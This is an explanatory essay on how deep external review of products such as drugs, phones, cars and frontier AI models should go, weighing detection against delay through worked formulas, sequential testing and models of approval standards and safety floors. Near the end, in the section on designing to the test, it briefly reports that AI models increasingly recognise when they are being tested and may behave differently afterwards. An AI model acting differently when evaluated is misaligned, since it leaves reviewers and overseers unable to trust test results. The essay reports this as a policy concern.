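# How deep should external review of a new technology go? What review catches and what it delays

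## What is external review, and what makes it deep or shallow?

External review is the examination of a product, or of the company that makes it, by people the company does not control. Government agencies review medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors before anyone may use them. Private laboratories and certifiers review mobile phones and some machinery. Outside evaluators also look at some frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), this typically happens only when the developer opts in or pays for it.

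The depth of a review is how much the reviewers can find out and what they can do about it, and it varies widely. One reviewer might get a week and the company's own summary, while another gets a year, the raw data and the legal power to forbid the sale. Deeper review should find more dangers, but it usually costs more and takes longer, and the people the product would help have to wait for it. Anyone designing a review therefore has to ask whether more depth always gives more protection, and how much delay it adds.

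### Who checks, and when

Most companies check their own products before selling them. This internal review can go badly wrong. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug against strep infections, after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The American Medical Association's laboratory was the first to test the medicine for toxicity, and only after doctors had reported deaths. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, opens with this case because it led Congress to pass the 1938 law that made companies show evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

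Internal reviewers know the product best and can see all of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why that isn't enough for AI developers. People inside a company can talk each other out of their doubts, and they may not foresee what outsiders will do with the product. A company that profits from a launch also has a reason to narrow its safety team's task or hurry the sign-off. The paper argues for outside auditing, so it can be expected to stress these weaknesses, but it also cites cases in which government institutes in Britain and the United States tested AI models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These cases are evidence that outsiders can add something, but they don't show how much.

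ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, sorts checks by who performs them. A "first-party" check is done by the maker. A "second-party" check is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer or a regulator protecting consumers. A "third-party" check is done by a body that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest. External review covers second- and third-party checks. It excludes audits by an outside consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control, because those still count as first-party.

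Timing also matters. Before release, reviewers can keep a danger from reaching the public, but they see the product only as it is that day. The European Union's *CE marking* guide describes the CE mark on many goods sold in Europe as the maker's statement that the product met EU rules when it went on the market. That may be good enough for a toy, but AI developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

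Postmarket surveillance means watching for harm after release, with power to warn, restrict or recall. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects, demand new warnings on labels, order further studies and can take a medicine off the market. These measures work only if someone carries them out. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite Moore and Furberg's count of the further studies companies owed on drugs newly approved in the United States in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

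### From declaration to approval

Official processes differ in who has to agree before a product goes on sale. People often use "approved" and "certified" loosely, for anything that has been through one of these processes.

With self-declaration, the maker alone vouches for the product. With notification, the maker tells an authority what it is about to sell, and may then have to wait, but needs no permission. With certification, an independent body examines the evidence and states that the product meets set requirements. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which keeps electronic devices from interfering with radio signals, uses both declaration and certification. For an LED bulb or a microwave oven, the FCC accepts the supplier's declaration. The supplier must have the product tested and keep the records, but files no application. A mobile phone contains a transmitter, so an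 accredited laboratory must test it and a private certification body must decide whether it passes. This is an example of delegation, in which a regulator lets the maker's own staff or a private body carry out part of the review.

Approval goes further, because the regulator itself can refuse. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation by two linked powers: the regulator makes the company test the product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A government can use either power alone, by restricting who enters a market without asking for tests, or by requiring tests and publishing the results without a veto. The two powers strengthen each other when combined, because the veto gives companies a reason to test the way the regulator wants, and the tests give the regulator evidence for its decision. *Certified Safe* proposes extending this arrangement to AI models.

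Most levels of review, from declaration to approval, exist within a single agency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* describes products that need approval, products that need only a notice, and products such as perfume and make-up that need no approval, except for most of the colour additives in them. The table adds the FCC's rule for phones and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) rule for cars. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) states that manufacturers, not the agency, certify vehicles.

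| Rung | Familiar product | What has to happen before sale in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Car | The maker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. |
| Notification | Dietary supplement with a new ingredient | The maker sends FDA a safety notice at least 75 days ahead. |
| Notification with a right to object | Infant formula | The maker submits the formula at least 90 days ahead, and FDA reviews it and can object. |
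| Certification | Mobile phone | An accredited laboratory tests the phone and a private body certifies it. |
| Clearance by comparison | Catheter (many types) | The maker shows FDA that the catheter is substantially equivalent to one legally on the market. |
| Approval | New prescription drug | The maker demonstrates safety and effectiveness, and FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. |

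The order reflects how hard it is to get permission, which is only loosely related to how thorough the review is. FDA never "approves" infant formula, but it inspects every formula plant at least once a year and analyses samples of the product. Phones rank one step higher, yet their certifier checks a much narrower set of technical requirements.

### The six parts of depth

The depth of an external review depends on six things: how much information the reviewers can see, how much time they have, how expert they are, how independent they are, whether they run their own tests or only read the maker's, and how much power they have to stop a release.

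Access means what the reviewers may see. An outside evaluator of an AI model may only be able to send it questions and read the answers, as any customer can. With more access, the evaluator can switch off the safety filters, read training records, interview staff or examine the model's internal workings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls depth of access a central difficulty in outside assessments of AI.

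What reviewers can do with that access depends on how much time they have. The 1938 drug law gave FDA 60 days to turn down an unsafe drug; in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress raised this to 180 days. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, which differ partly in how long the audits take. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system with limited inside information. At the second, they spend months and also look at the company's practices. The third level takes several years, and the fourth is continuous verification strict enough to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the two lower levels to catch honest mistakes but probably not fraud, and in January 2026 they judged that the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

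Expertise depends partly on hiring, and governments often struggle to recruit and keep specialists in a fast-moving field. It also depends on how well anyone understands the technology's risks. Drug reviewers have a fairly settled list of things that tend to go wrong, such as liver damage, and established ways to measure each. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI reviewers have no comparable list, and that some possible harms may be ones nobody has thought of. Even an agency that hired the best people available might not know what to look for.

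The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality as freedom from bias and conflicts of interest. A reviewer can be independent without being impartial. For example, an accounting firm is legally separate from the company it audits, but if a few large clients provide most of its income, it still has a strong reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues attribute audit failures like those at Enron and Wirecard to this incentive.

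The depth of a review also depends on who runs the tests. FDA experts generally evaluate the results of laboratory, animal and human studies run by the manufacturers, although the agency does test batches of certain biological products, including vaccines. Reading the maker's results is a weaker check than repeating the experiment, since the reader depends on what the maker recorded and handed over. How much weaker depends on who decides how the tests are done. Drug companies have to register their trials with the regulator and follow its rules on method, and the regulator sees results on roughly the same schedule as the company. A reader who gets a finished report on tests the company chose is in a much worse position.

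Power is what reviewers can do about a bad finding. They may be able to forbid the release, delay it, attach conditions, or publish a warning, or they may only be able to tell the company.

A review can be deep on some of these parts and shallow on others, as with car safety in the United States. NHTSA buys new cars from ordinary dealerships, so that it gets the same cars customers do, and pays independent laboratories to test them using its own step-by-step procedures. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of this programme, dates it to 1968. When a car appears to fail, the agency investigates, and the case can end in a recall. This review is deeper on independence and testing than FDA's review of most drugs. But NHTSA does not approve cars before they are sold, so people are already driving the car by the time a laboratory finds a fault.

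### What a review catches and what it misses

Coverage is the share of the dangers within a review's scope that the review catches. If a product has ten faults of the kind reviewers are looking for and they find six, coverage is 60%. Nobody can calculate it at the time of the review, because the faults reviewers missed come to light only later, if at all. Estimates usually rely on recalls, accidents and withdrawals, which also depend on how hard people look for problems after release.

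Coverage also depends on how reviewers define what they are reviewing. Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit of an AI company can be right about the system examined and still mislead. The auditors may confirm that the company's main public product is well controlled while the company runs a riskier version internally, with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.

Breadth is the share of products that get any review, however shallow. NHTSA reviews only a sample of vehicles each year, while nearly every new drug must go through FDA review. Breadth and depth draw on the same staff. An agency with fifty reviewers can assign all of them to one product or one to each of fifty products, and it isn't obvious in advance which would prevent more harm.

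Reviewers with the power to stop a release can make two kinds of mistake. They can let a dangerous product through (a false approval), or they can block or delay a product that is safe enough (a false rejection). Because delays count, a safe product is falsely rejected for as long as it waits for review. With the same information, stricter reviewers make fewer false approvals but more false rejections. Better information can reduce both, which is the main argument for making review deeper rather than just stricter.

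### Where delay comes from

Delay is how long review and the gathering of evidence for it postpone release. It has three parts, which need different remedies.

For medicines, producing the evidence is usually the largest source of delay. A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, and Phases II and III test for safety and effectiveness in patients. Carpenter and Ezell attribute the main cost of approval regulation to these experiments rather than to the agency's decision. A careful company would run some trials anyway, so only the extra testing it does because the regulator's standard of proof is higher than its own counts as delay.

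Queueing is the time a finished application waits for a reviewer, and it protects nobody. It depends on how many applications arrive and how many reviewers there are, so more money and staff can shorten it without making the review shallower.

Review time is the time reviewers spend reading, asking questions, testing and deciding. An undated FDA page puts the average for an innovative new drug at six months. Where the law sets a fixed waiting period, the maker must wait however closely officials study the file. For example, the maker of a supplement with a new ingredient must give 75 days' notice.

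It is risky to judge a review by how long it takes, because the same six months could be spent repeating the maker's most important experiment or checking that the paperwork is complete. Intermediate review adds substantial cost and delay but does not independently test the main safety claims. Whether it is worth the wait depends on what it catches.

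## How does depth change what is caught and what waiting costs?

To compare reviews of different depths, it helps to put the harm they prevent and the benefits they hold back on the same scale. A simple formula does this:

V = p·H·q − B·t

V is the net value of the review. The chance that the product has a serious defect is p, and H is the harm the defect would do after release. The chance that the review finds the defect and someone acts on it is q. B is the benefit the public loses for each month without the product, and t is the delay in months. So p·H·q is the harm the review can be expected to prevent, and B·t is the benefit lost by waiting. H and B need the same unit, such as years of healthy life or millions of dollars.

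Suppose a product has a 5% chance of a defect that would do 1,000 units of harm, and the public loses 3 units for each month of waiting. The expected harm without review is 50 units, so no review can reduce expected harm by more than that. The regulator can skip the review or spend two, six or twelve months on it. The best choice depends on the detection curve, which is how q rises as the review gets longer and deeper. The table compares a product whose likely defects are easy to find with one whose defects show up only under deep testing.

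| Delay | Cost of waiting | Easy defects: chance of detection | Easy defects: net value | Hard defects: chance of detection | Hard defects: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 months | 6 | 50% | 19 | 5% | −3.5 |
| 6 months | 18 | 70% | 17 | 15% | −10.5 |
| 12 months | 36 | 80% | 4 | 90% | 9 |

The two-month review is best when defects are easy to find, though even the twelve-month review is better than none. If defects are hard to find, only the twelve-month review is worth doing. The six-month review is the worst option in that case, because it causes half the delay of the twelve-month review but has only a sixth of the chance of finding anything.

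A regulator that deepened its reviews one step at a time could easily miss that, for hard defects, most of the benefit comes in the last six months. The first two months prevent 2.5 units of harm and cost 6, and the next four prevent another 5 and cost 12, so a sensible official might conclude that further review isn't worthwhile. The last six months prevent 37.5 and cost 18.

The case for deep review also depends heavily on the chance of a defect. If that chance is 3% rather than 5%, the twelve-month review of hard defects prevents 27 units of harm but the delay causes 36, so the best choice is no review at all. The break-even point is 4%. Regulators rarely know the risk of a new product to within a percentage point, so two careful people could reasonably disagree about whether the same product needs a year of review or none.

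A review of middling depth can still be the best choice. If the easy defects would do 2,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the three reviews are worth 44, 52 and 44, so the six-month review is best. The best depth depends on the shape of the detection curve and how much is at stake.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the delay to safe products but not the loss when reviewers wrongly block them. A safe product that provides 3 units of benefit a month for ten years provides 360 in total. If reviewers wrongly block 2% of safe products, the expected loss is about 7 units per product reviewed, which would cut the value of the deep review of hard defects from 9 to about 2. Fixed fees reduce the value further and matter most for products with few buyers, for which both the harm prevented and the benefit delayed are small.

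H also depends on what happens after release, though the formula treats it as fixed. If doctors would notice the problem and regulators would withdraw the product after 300 units of harm, then H is 300, and the twelve-month review isn't worth it for either type of defect. Relying on withdrawal works only if it is quick and cheap. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models a case in which some information about harm appears only once the activity is under way, when undoing it is costly.

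Finally, the formula holds the maker's behaviour fixed. But makers may take less care when they expect a weak review, and the approval standard affects which products they choose to test.

### Which defects are easy to find?

There is little hard data on how detection changes with the depth of review, but the way a defect shows up gives a good idea of how deep a review must go to find it.

Defects are easy to find when they are present in every unit and do harm quickly. Every bottle of the 1937 sulfanilamide medicine contained poison, and a basic toxicity test would probably have revealed it. A competent reviewer with a checklist can also find many missing documents, wrong dimensions and known design errors in the first few weeks.

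Rare harms are much harder to catch. Suppose a medicine causes a serious illness in one patient in 1,000, and the illness is unusual enough that three cases in a trial would alarm reviewers but one or two would not. The chance of seeing at least three cases is under 1% in a trial of 300 patients, 8% with 1,000 patients, 58% with 3,000 and 94% with 6,000. A trial of 1,000 patients is expensive and would still miss the problem more than nine times in ten.

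Slow harms are even harder to catch, because enrolling more patients doesn't help if the trial is too short. A six-month trial can't find an illness that takes ten months to develop. Deliberate concealment also takes deep review to catch, because a reviewer who relies on the company's own records will see what the company wants seen.

Most products could have several kinds of defects. If the defect in the worked example is equally likely to be easy or hard to find, the two-, six- and twelve-month reviews are worth about 8, 3 and 6.5 respectively. A quick check or a thorough investigation is then better than the six-month compromise.

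Economic theory offers a more general reason why shallow review can achieve nothing. Information is useful only if it could change a decision. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being defective, is worth 360 units if it is safe, and does 1,000 units of harm if it isn't. The regulator should release it unless the chance of a defect is above about 26%. A weak test that gives a warning for 60% of defective products and 40% of safe ones is pointless here, because a warning raises the chance of a defect only to 7% and the regulator releases the product anyway. With a better test that gives a warning for 90% of defective products and 5% of safe ones, a warning would raise the chance to 49%, and the regulator would block the product.

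Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz made a general version of this argument in 1984. According to Chade and Schlee's *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000), the argument is that the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Unless the information is useless, its returns must therefore increase over some range, as they do for hard defects in the table. Radner and Stiglitz also gave a few examples that break their assumptions and have diminishing returns throughout.

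*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the result depends on how the tests are chosen. If the decision-maker always gets the most useful test for a given amount of information, even the first bit has some value and marginal returns never increase. For example, a test that finds only one defect in twenty but never gives a false alarm is worth something, because a regulator can act on its warnings. If the decision-maker gets the least useful test, a small amount of information is almost always worthless.

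Whitmeyer measures information rather than months of review, so the theorem doesn't translate directly into a rule about delay. Still, it suggests that who designs the tests could matter as much as how long they take, because a company that wants approval has no reason to pick the test most likely to prevent it. In the laboratory experiment in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers used private information to select their samples to try to win approval, much as theory predicted. The participants who judged their results behaved less predictably.

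### When should testing stop?

The worked example fixes the length of the review in advance, but reviewers learn as they go and can sometimes stop early. American statisticians worked on this problem while advising the military on weapons tests during the Second World War. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes a letter in which one of them, Allen Wallis, recalled the idea that a test might be less efficient than the classical ones if it ran to its full length, but more than make up for that with a good chance of finishing early.

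Abraham Wald turned this idea into a method called sequential analysis. The tester first chooses how much risk of each kind of mistake to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide (Wald, 1945, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*).

Suppose a safe device fails in 1% of trials and a defective one fails in 5%, and the reviewers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a safe device and a 5% risk of passing a defective one. After each trial they update a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results would be if the device were defective than if it were safe. A failure multiplies the ratio by 5, and a success multiplies it by about 0.96. The reviewers reject the device if the ratio reaches 19 and pass it if the ratio falls to 1/19. They would therefore reject it if two of the first eight trials failed, and pass it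 if the first 72 trials all succeeded.

A test of fixed size needs 181 trials to keep both risks at or below 5%. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs about 107 trials on average if the device is safe and 64 if it is defective. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average when choosing between two simple hypotheses like these. Even so, Medlin, Dennis and colleagues found that recent American defence testing had underused the method, which began there and could save a lot of money and time.

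Sequential testing reduces delay only when useful evidence arrives before the test ends. If a side effect takes ten months to appear, good results at month two don't justify ending the test.

Wald's method also takes the acceptable error risks as given, however many people the decision will affect. In 1963, the statistician Francis Anscombe addressed this by modeling a trial of two treatments. Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2018), in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, explain that the model includes everyone who will ever receive either treatment, including the patients in the trial. Half the trial patients get the worse treatment, so a longer trial exposes more people to it and leaves fewer to benefit from the result. A shorter trial is more likely to pick the wrong treatment for everyone else.

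So testing should be longer for common diseases than for rare ones, but not in proportion to the number of patients. Jobjörnsson and Christensen cite a related result for trials of fixed size: the best size grows no faster than the square root of the number of patients with the disease. If one disease has a hundred times as many patients as another, its ideal trial is at most about ten times as large. They note that, in practice, large confirmatory drug trials often have a fixed size or allow only one or two early looks at the data.

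### How approval standards change what companies test

Wald's model has one person who both pays for the tests and makes the decision. With medicines, the company pays for most of the tests and the regulator decides. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) rebuild Wald's model with the company and the regulator as separate players.

The company and the regulator see the same results and share an estimate of the chance that the drug is good. The company profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. It keeps testing until the estimate rises to the regulator's approval standard, or falls so low that further research isn't worth the money. If the regulator raises the standard, approval is harder to reach, so the company gives up sooner after bad results. A higher standard therefore leads to fewer false approvals, but companies also abandon more good drugs before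 the regulator can judge them.

A regulator that decides case by case tends to ask for too much evidence, since it doesn't pay for the extra studies. Henry and Ottaviani show that both the regulator and the company do better if the regulator commits to a somewhat more lenient standard before research starts. A slight relaxation does the regulator almost no harm, and it keeps the company testing for longer.

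Their more controversial result is that a company-led regime produces more total welfare than a strict regulator when research is expensive enough or delay does enough harm. In this regime, which is closer to American practice before 1938, the company decides when it has done enough research and asks for approval once. If research were free and delay harmless, the regime would be worse than a strict regulator because too many bad drugs would get through.

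I would not read this as a general case for weak review, but the reason needs stating carefully.

 

In the main version of the model, the regulator cares only about patients, while total welfare also includes the company's profits and research costs, so the regulator is almost bound to look too strict. Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that counts both the patients' and the company's interests. Sometimes this regulator should commit to a stricter standard than it would choose case by case, to discourage companies from running trials of unpromising drugs. The model also assumes that all results are public, which protects patients from a company that would rather hide them.

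*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) drops the assumption that the standard stays the same throughout. The best standard in its model starts high and falls when results are bad enough that the company would otherwise quit. Lowering the standard keeps the company testing a drug that might still work, but it also makes approvals after long testing more likely to be mistakes. McClellan compares this to FDA's 2018 proposal to relax a requirement for Alzheimer's drugs after many trials had failed, although that case involved many drugs and the model has only one.

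Companies may also know more about their product than the regulator. McClellan finds that the regulator can sometimes use a fast track to get them to reveal what they know. A confident company gets a lower standard at first, but if results turn bad, the standard jumps above the original one. A company that is only pretending to be confident knows this is likely to happen, so the fast track is less attractive to it.

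A company has more reason to test a drug it knows is ineffective when approval is worth more money. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million, an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing and an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it has no reason to run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

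The trial is equally rigorous in both cases, but different products enter it, so p in the net-value formula depends on the review. To keep the bluffers out, the chance that a bad product passes has to be below the ratio of the trial's cost to the profit from approval. That ratio is 1% in the billion-dollar case.

Stricter standards can also keep good products out. With the same figures, a company with an effective drug would not run the trial if approval were worth less than $12.5 million. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count these missing products as errors and assume that companies choose both whether to run a trial and how large to make it. They find that a looser threshold attracts weaker products, while a stricter one can deter worthwhile products with low revenues, such as drugs for rare diseases. They apply the model to three major categories of drugs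 and conclude that the usual 5% threshold fits the median revenues well. A single threshold will still be too loose for some very profitable drugs and too strict for some unprofitable ones.

A regulator could instead keep the standard and pay for part of the testing. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, model a company that tests in stages and can stop after any of them. If the product wins approval, the regulator refunds part of the cost. In simulations based on antibiotic data, this raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard non-sequential trials. The company still loses what it spent if the product fails. This matters because, as McClellan points out, making companies pay for trials helps separate those that believe in their product from those that don't.

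Regulators can also rely more on what they learn after release. In *Regulation with experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model testing before release together with learning and possible withdrawal afterwards, and compare prior approval with withdrawal powers and legal liability. They conclude that where governments require prior approval, the standard should be lenient. That advice is easier to accept for a product that can be recalled in a week than for one whose harm is permanent or takes years to notice.

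## Can partial review be worse than no review?

In the worked example, a six-month review of a product with hard-to-find defects was worse than no review, because the detection curve was still low when the review ended. Critics of intermediate review sometimes go further and say it puts people in more danger than no review would.

A review can fail to be worthwhile without making a product less safe. The six-month review prevented 7.5 units of harm but added 18 units of waiting, so it was not worthwhile, even though it made the product slightly safer. A review usually lowers safety only if it changes how makers or users behave. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn of both outcomes in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They write that if lawmakers ignore whether companies can comply with a rule, the result is "window dressing" at best and counterproductive at worst.

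People with opposite politics argue that partial review can be worse than none. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, uses this argument against government approval of AI models, and would rely instead on companies' own testing and on lawsuits. The AI Now Institute, which advocates strict rules, warns in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak regulation can be as harmful as none because it legitimises what the industry already does. So even if a partial review is worse than none, a government still has to decide whether to abandon it or make it more thorough.

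A small reduction in the maker's care can cancel the benefit of a shallow review, but not of a deep one. The expected harm that gets past a review is p·H·(1 − q). In the worked example, a review that finds 15% of defects reduces expected harm from 50 units to 42.5. If the maker then takes less care and the chance of a defect rises from 5% to 6%, the remaining harm is 51 units, which is worse than with no review. With a review that finds 90% of defects, the chance of a defect would have to rise above 50% before the public was worse off.

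### Fixed costs and large firms

A company has to prepare its file, pay its laboratories and wait, whether or not the reviewers find anything. This is the simplest argument against intermediate review, and it mostly supports the claim that such review is poor value. It supports the claim that such review makes people less safe only when the new product is safer than the one it would replace, because people keep using the old one during the review.

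Fixed costs also favour large firms. If preparing for review costs $2 million, that is 0.2% of sales for a company that expects to sell $1 billion, but 20% for a start-up that expects to sell $10 million. Lyons argues that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb such costs much more easily than smaller rivals, and that a licensing scheme would therefore reduce competition.

The effect on safety is less clear, because it depends on which companies would leave the market and how careful they were. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Guha and the same co-authors, warns that licensing could impede useful safety research by developers with few resources. But a regulator may find it easier to watch five companies than fifty.

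### Makers who leave safety to others

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both companies.

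In the simplest version, the developer moves first and brings the product to safety level s0, and the specialist then raises it to s1. Safer products earn more, and the companies share the revenue. Each pays for its own safety work, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount:

Developer's payoff = δ·r·s1 − c0·s0²

Specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)·r·s1 − c1·(s1 − s0)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c0 and c1 set how expensive safety work is for each company. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally and each earns 1 per unit of final safety, so δ is 0.5 and r is 2. Let c0 and c1 both be 0.5.

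The specialist moves last, so we work out its choice first. It adds exactly 1 unit of safety, whatever the developer has done, because any more would cost more than it earns. The developer knows this and also invests 1. Final safety is 2, and each company's payoff is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.6, which is below the 2 it already reaches. The developer can then invest nothing, because the specialist will have to bring the product up to 1.6 by itself. The specialist still makes a small profit by doing so, which it prefers to leaving the market. The developer loses 0.4 in revenue and saves 0.5 in costs, so its payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

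The table shows how the result changes with the level of the floor and the company it applies to.

| Safety floor | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 on specialist | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 on specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 3 on specialist | 0.55 | 3 | 2.85 | 0 |
| 1.5 on developer | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.375 | 2 |
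| 1.1 on developer, 2.2 on specialist | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.595 | 1.595 |

A floor below 1.5 on the specialist changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, and one above 2 raises it again, although the developer then does only enough to keep the specialist in business. A regulator could easily misread the 1.6 case, because the specialist it watches has increased its safety work by 60%.

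Floors on both companies fix the problem by limiting how far the developer can cut back. They can also leave both companies better off, as in the last row. Each company benefits when the other invests, but neither can trust the other to invest more than is in its own interest unless a floor requires it. The developer's floor has to be high enough, though. With the specialist's floor at 1.6, the developer is still better off cutting back if its own floor is 0.4, but not if it is 0.5.

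The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist alone will reduce safety, given costs of this form and any split that gives both companies some revenue. In a later version of the paper, they add investment in performance and find the same effect whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. Safety never falls when the floor applies only to the developer.

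The model is about weak and misplaced standards, not depth of inspection as such. A weak standard is a minimum at or below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. In the model, companies always comply with the standard or leave the market. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for general readers in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer adds that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use audits, liability or taxes.

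A shallow inspection might work like a low minimum standard, because in practice companies have to meet only the standard that inspectors can check. That extension is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The model also treats the two companies' safety work as interchangeable and leaves out competition, which might hurt a developer that cut back on safety.

### False assurance among users

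A certificate can also do harm by making people less careful. It is evidence that a company is trustworthy only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. If they are less likely to have it, customers should treat it as a warning.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this on privacy seals for websites. He checked sites with seals against data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites with new email addresses, counted the junk mail and scanned downloads for spyware. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. A customer who used only TRUSTe-certified sites would therefore have been more than twice as likely to encounter an untrustworthy site as a customer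 who used only the others.

TRUSTe's checks were light. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, none of which led TRUSTe to require a member to change anything. TRUSTe also collected fees from the sites it certified. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

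Edelman suggests that worthless seals survive because some customers are slow to learn to ignore them, or never do. If customers did learn, companies should in theory stop paying for the seals. Good companies that join early can build a reputation for a seal that worse companies later exploit.

This is the best evidence here for false assurance, but it has limits. SiteAdvisor didn't measure quite what TRUSTe promised, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The figures show that worse websites were more likely to have the seal, not that the seal made any website worse. That can happen because the seal was voluntary. If every product must go through review, the worst companies can't be the only ones to apply.

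Edelman also studied BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, and found that it was some evidence of trustworthiness. Neither issuer did anything like a drug trial, so the comparison suggests that partial review can be useful if its standards are high enough to deter bad applicants. It may also matter who pays for the review. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, written by someone who works in certification, reports that in every market the writer has worked in, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays it and can decline to renew.

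### Designing to the test

Suppose reviewers check ten of the hundred ways in which a product could fail. A company with a fixed safety budget has a reason to move its staff onto those ten. This is what the regulator wanted if the ten are the most dangerous, but if they are just the easiest to measure, the product may pass while the other ninety risks get worse.

AI is especially vulnerable to this problem. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that a model's score on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) does not indicate how it will perform after release, so rules based on those scores can't prevent harm in use. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* extends this concern to any examination of a finished model, because its behaviour during testing doesn't reliably predict its behaviour afterwards. *How valuable are weak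 AI safety regulations* points out that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A required test also gives companies a target to optimise for.

Similarly, if the law requires a company to follow its own published safety plan, the company may write a plan that commits it to very little.

A review achieves little for the effort if its test predicts little. It would lower safety only if it also pulled staff away from more useful work or persuaded someone to release a model they would otherwise have held back. Both could happen, but a company that was doing no useful safety work has no staff to pull away from it.

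### What shallow review can still achieve

Makers may take more care when someone else is checking, though the case against partial review assumes that they relax. Suppose a safety test costs a company $1 million. Reviewers notice a missing test 30% of the time, and the resulting delay costs the company $5 million. Skipping the test then costs $1.5 million on average, so even a company that cares only about money should run it. Reviewers who would miss most omissions can therefore still get almost every company to do the test.

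This could make the six-month review worthwhile. If the prospect of review cut the chance of a hard defect from 5% to 3%, and reviewers still caught 15% of those defects, expected harm would fall from 50 units to 25.5. The review would then prevent 24.5 units of harm at a cost of 18, for a net value of 6.5 instead of −10.5.

TRUSTe itself provides some evidence of this. TRUSTe (2006) replied to Edelman that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. The company was defending its own product, and even rewording a privacy policy would count as a change. Still, the claim is compatible with Edelman's figures, because light checks could have improved many careless sites while failing to keep out the dishonest ones. Deterrence works best on companies that know what they ought to do and are tempted to skip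 it. It does much less about defects nobody has thought of or companies good at hiding things.

A review can also produce information that is useful later. The weak test in the earlier example was worthless because a warning could not change the decision to release the product. The same warning might still change what regulators look for in the next product, or how closely they watch this one after release. If a review loses 10.5 units on the first product but its lessons are worth 2 units on each of the next ten, the net gain is 9.5 units.

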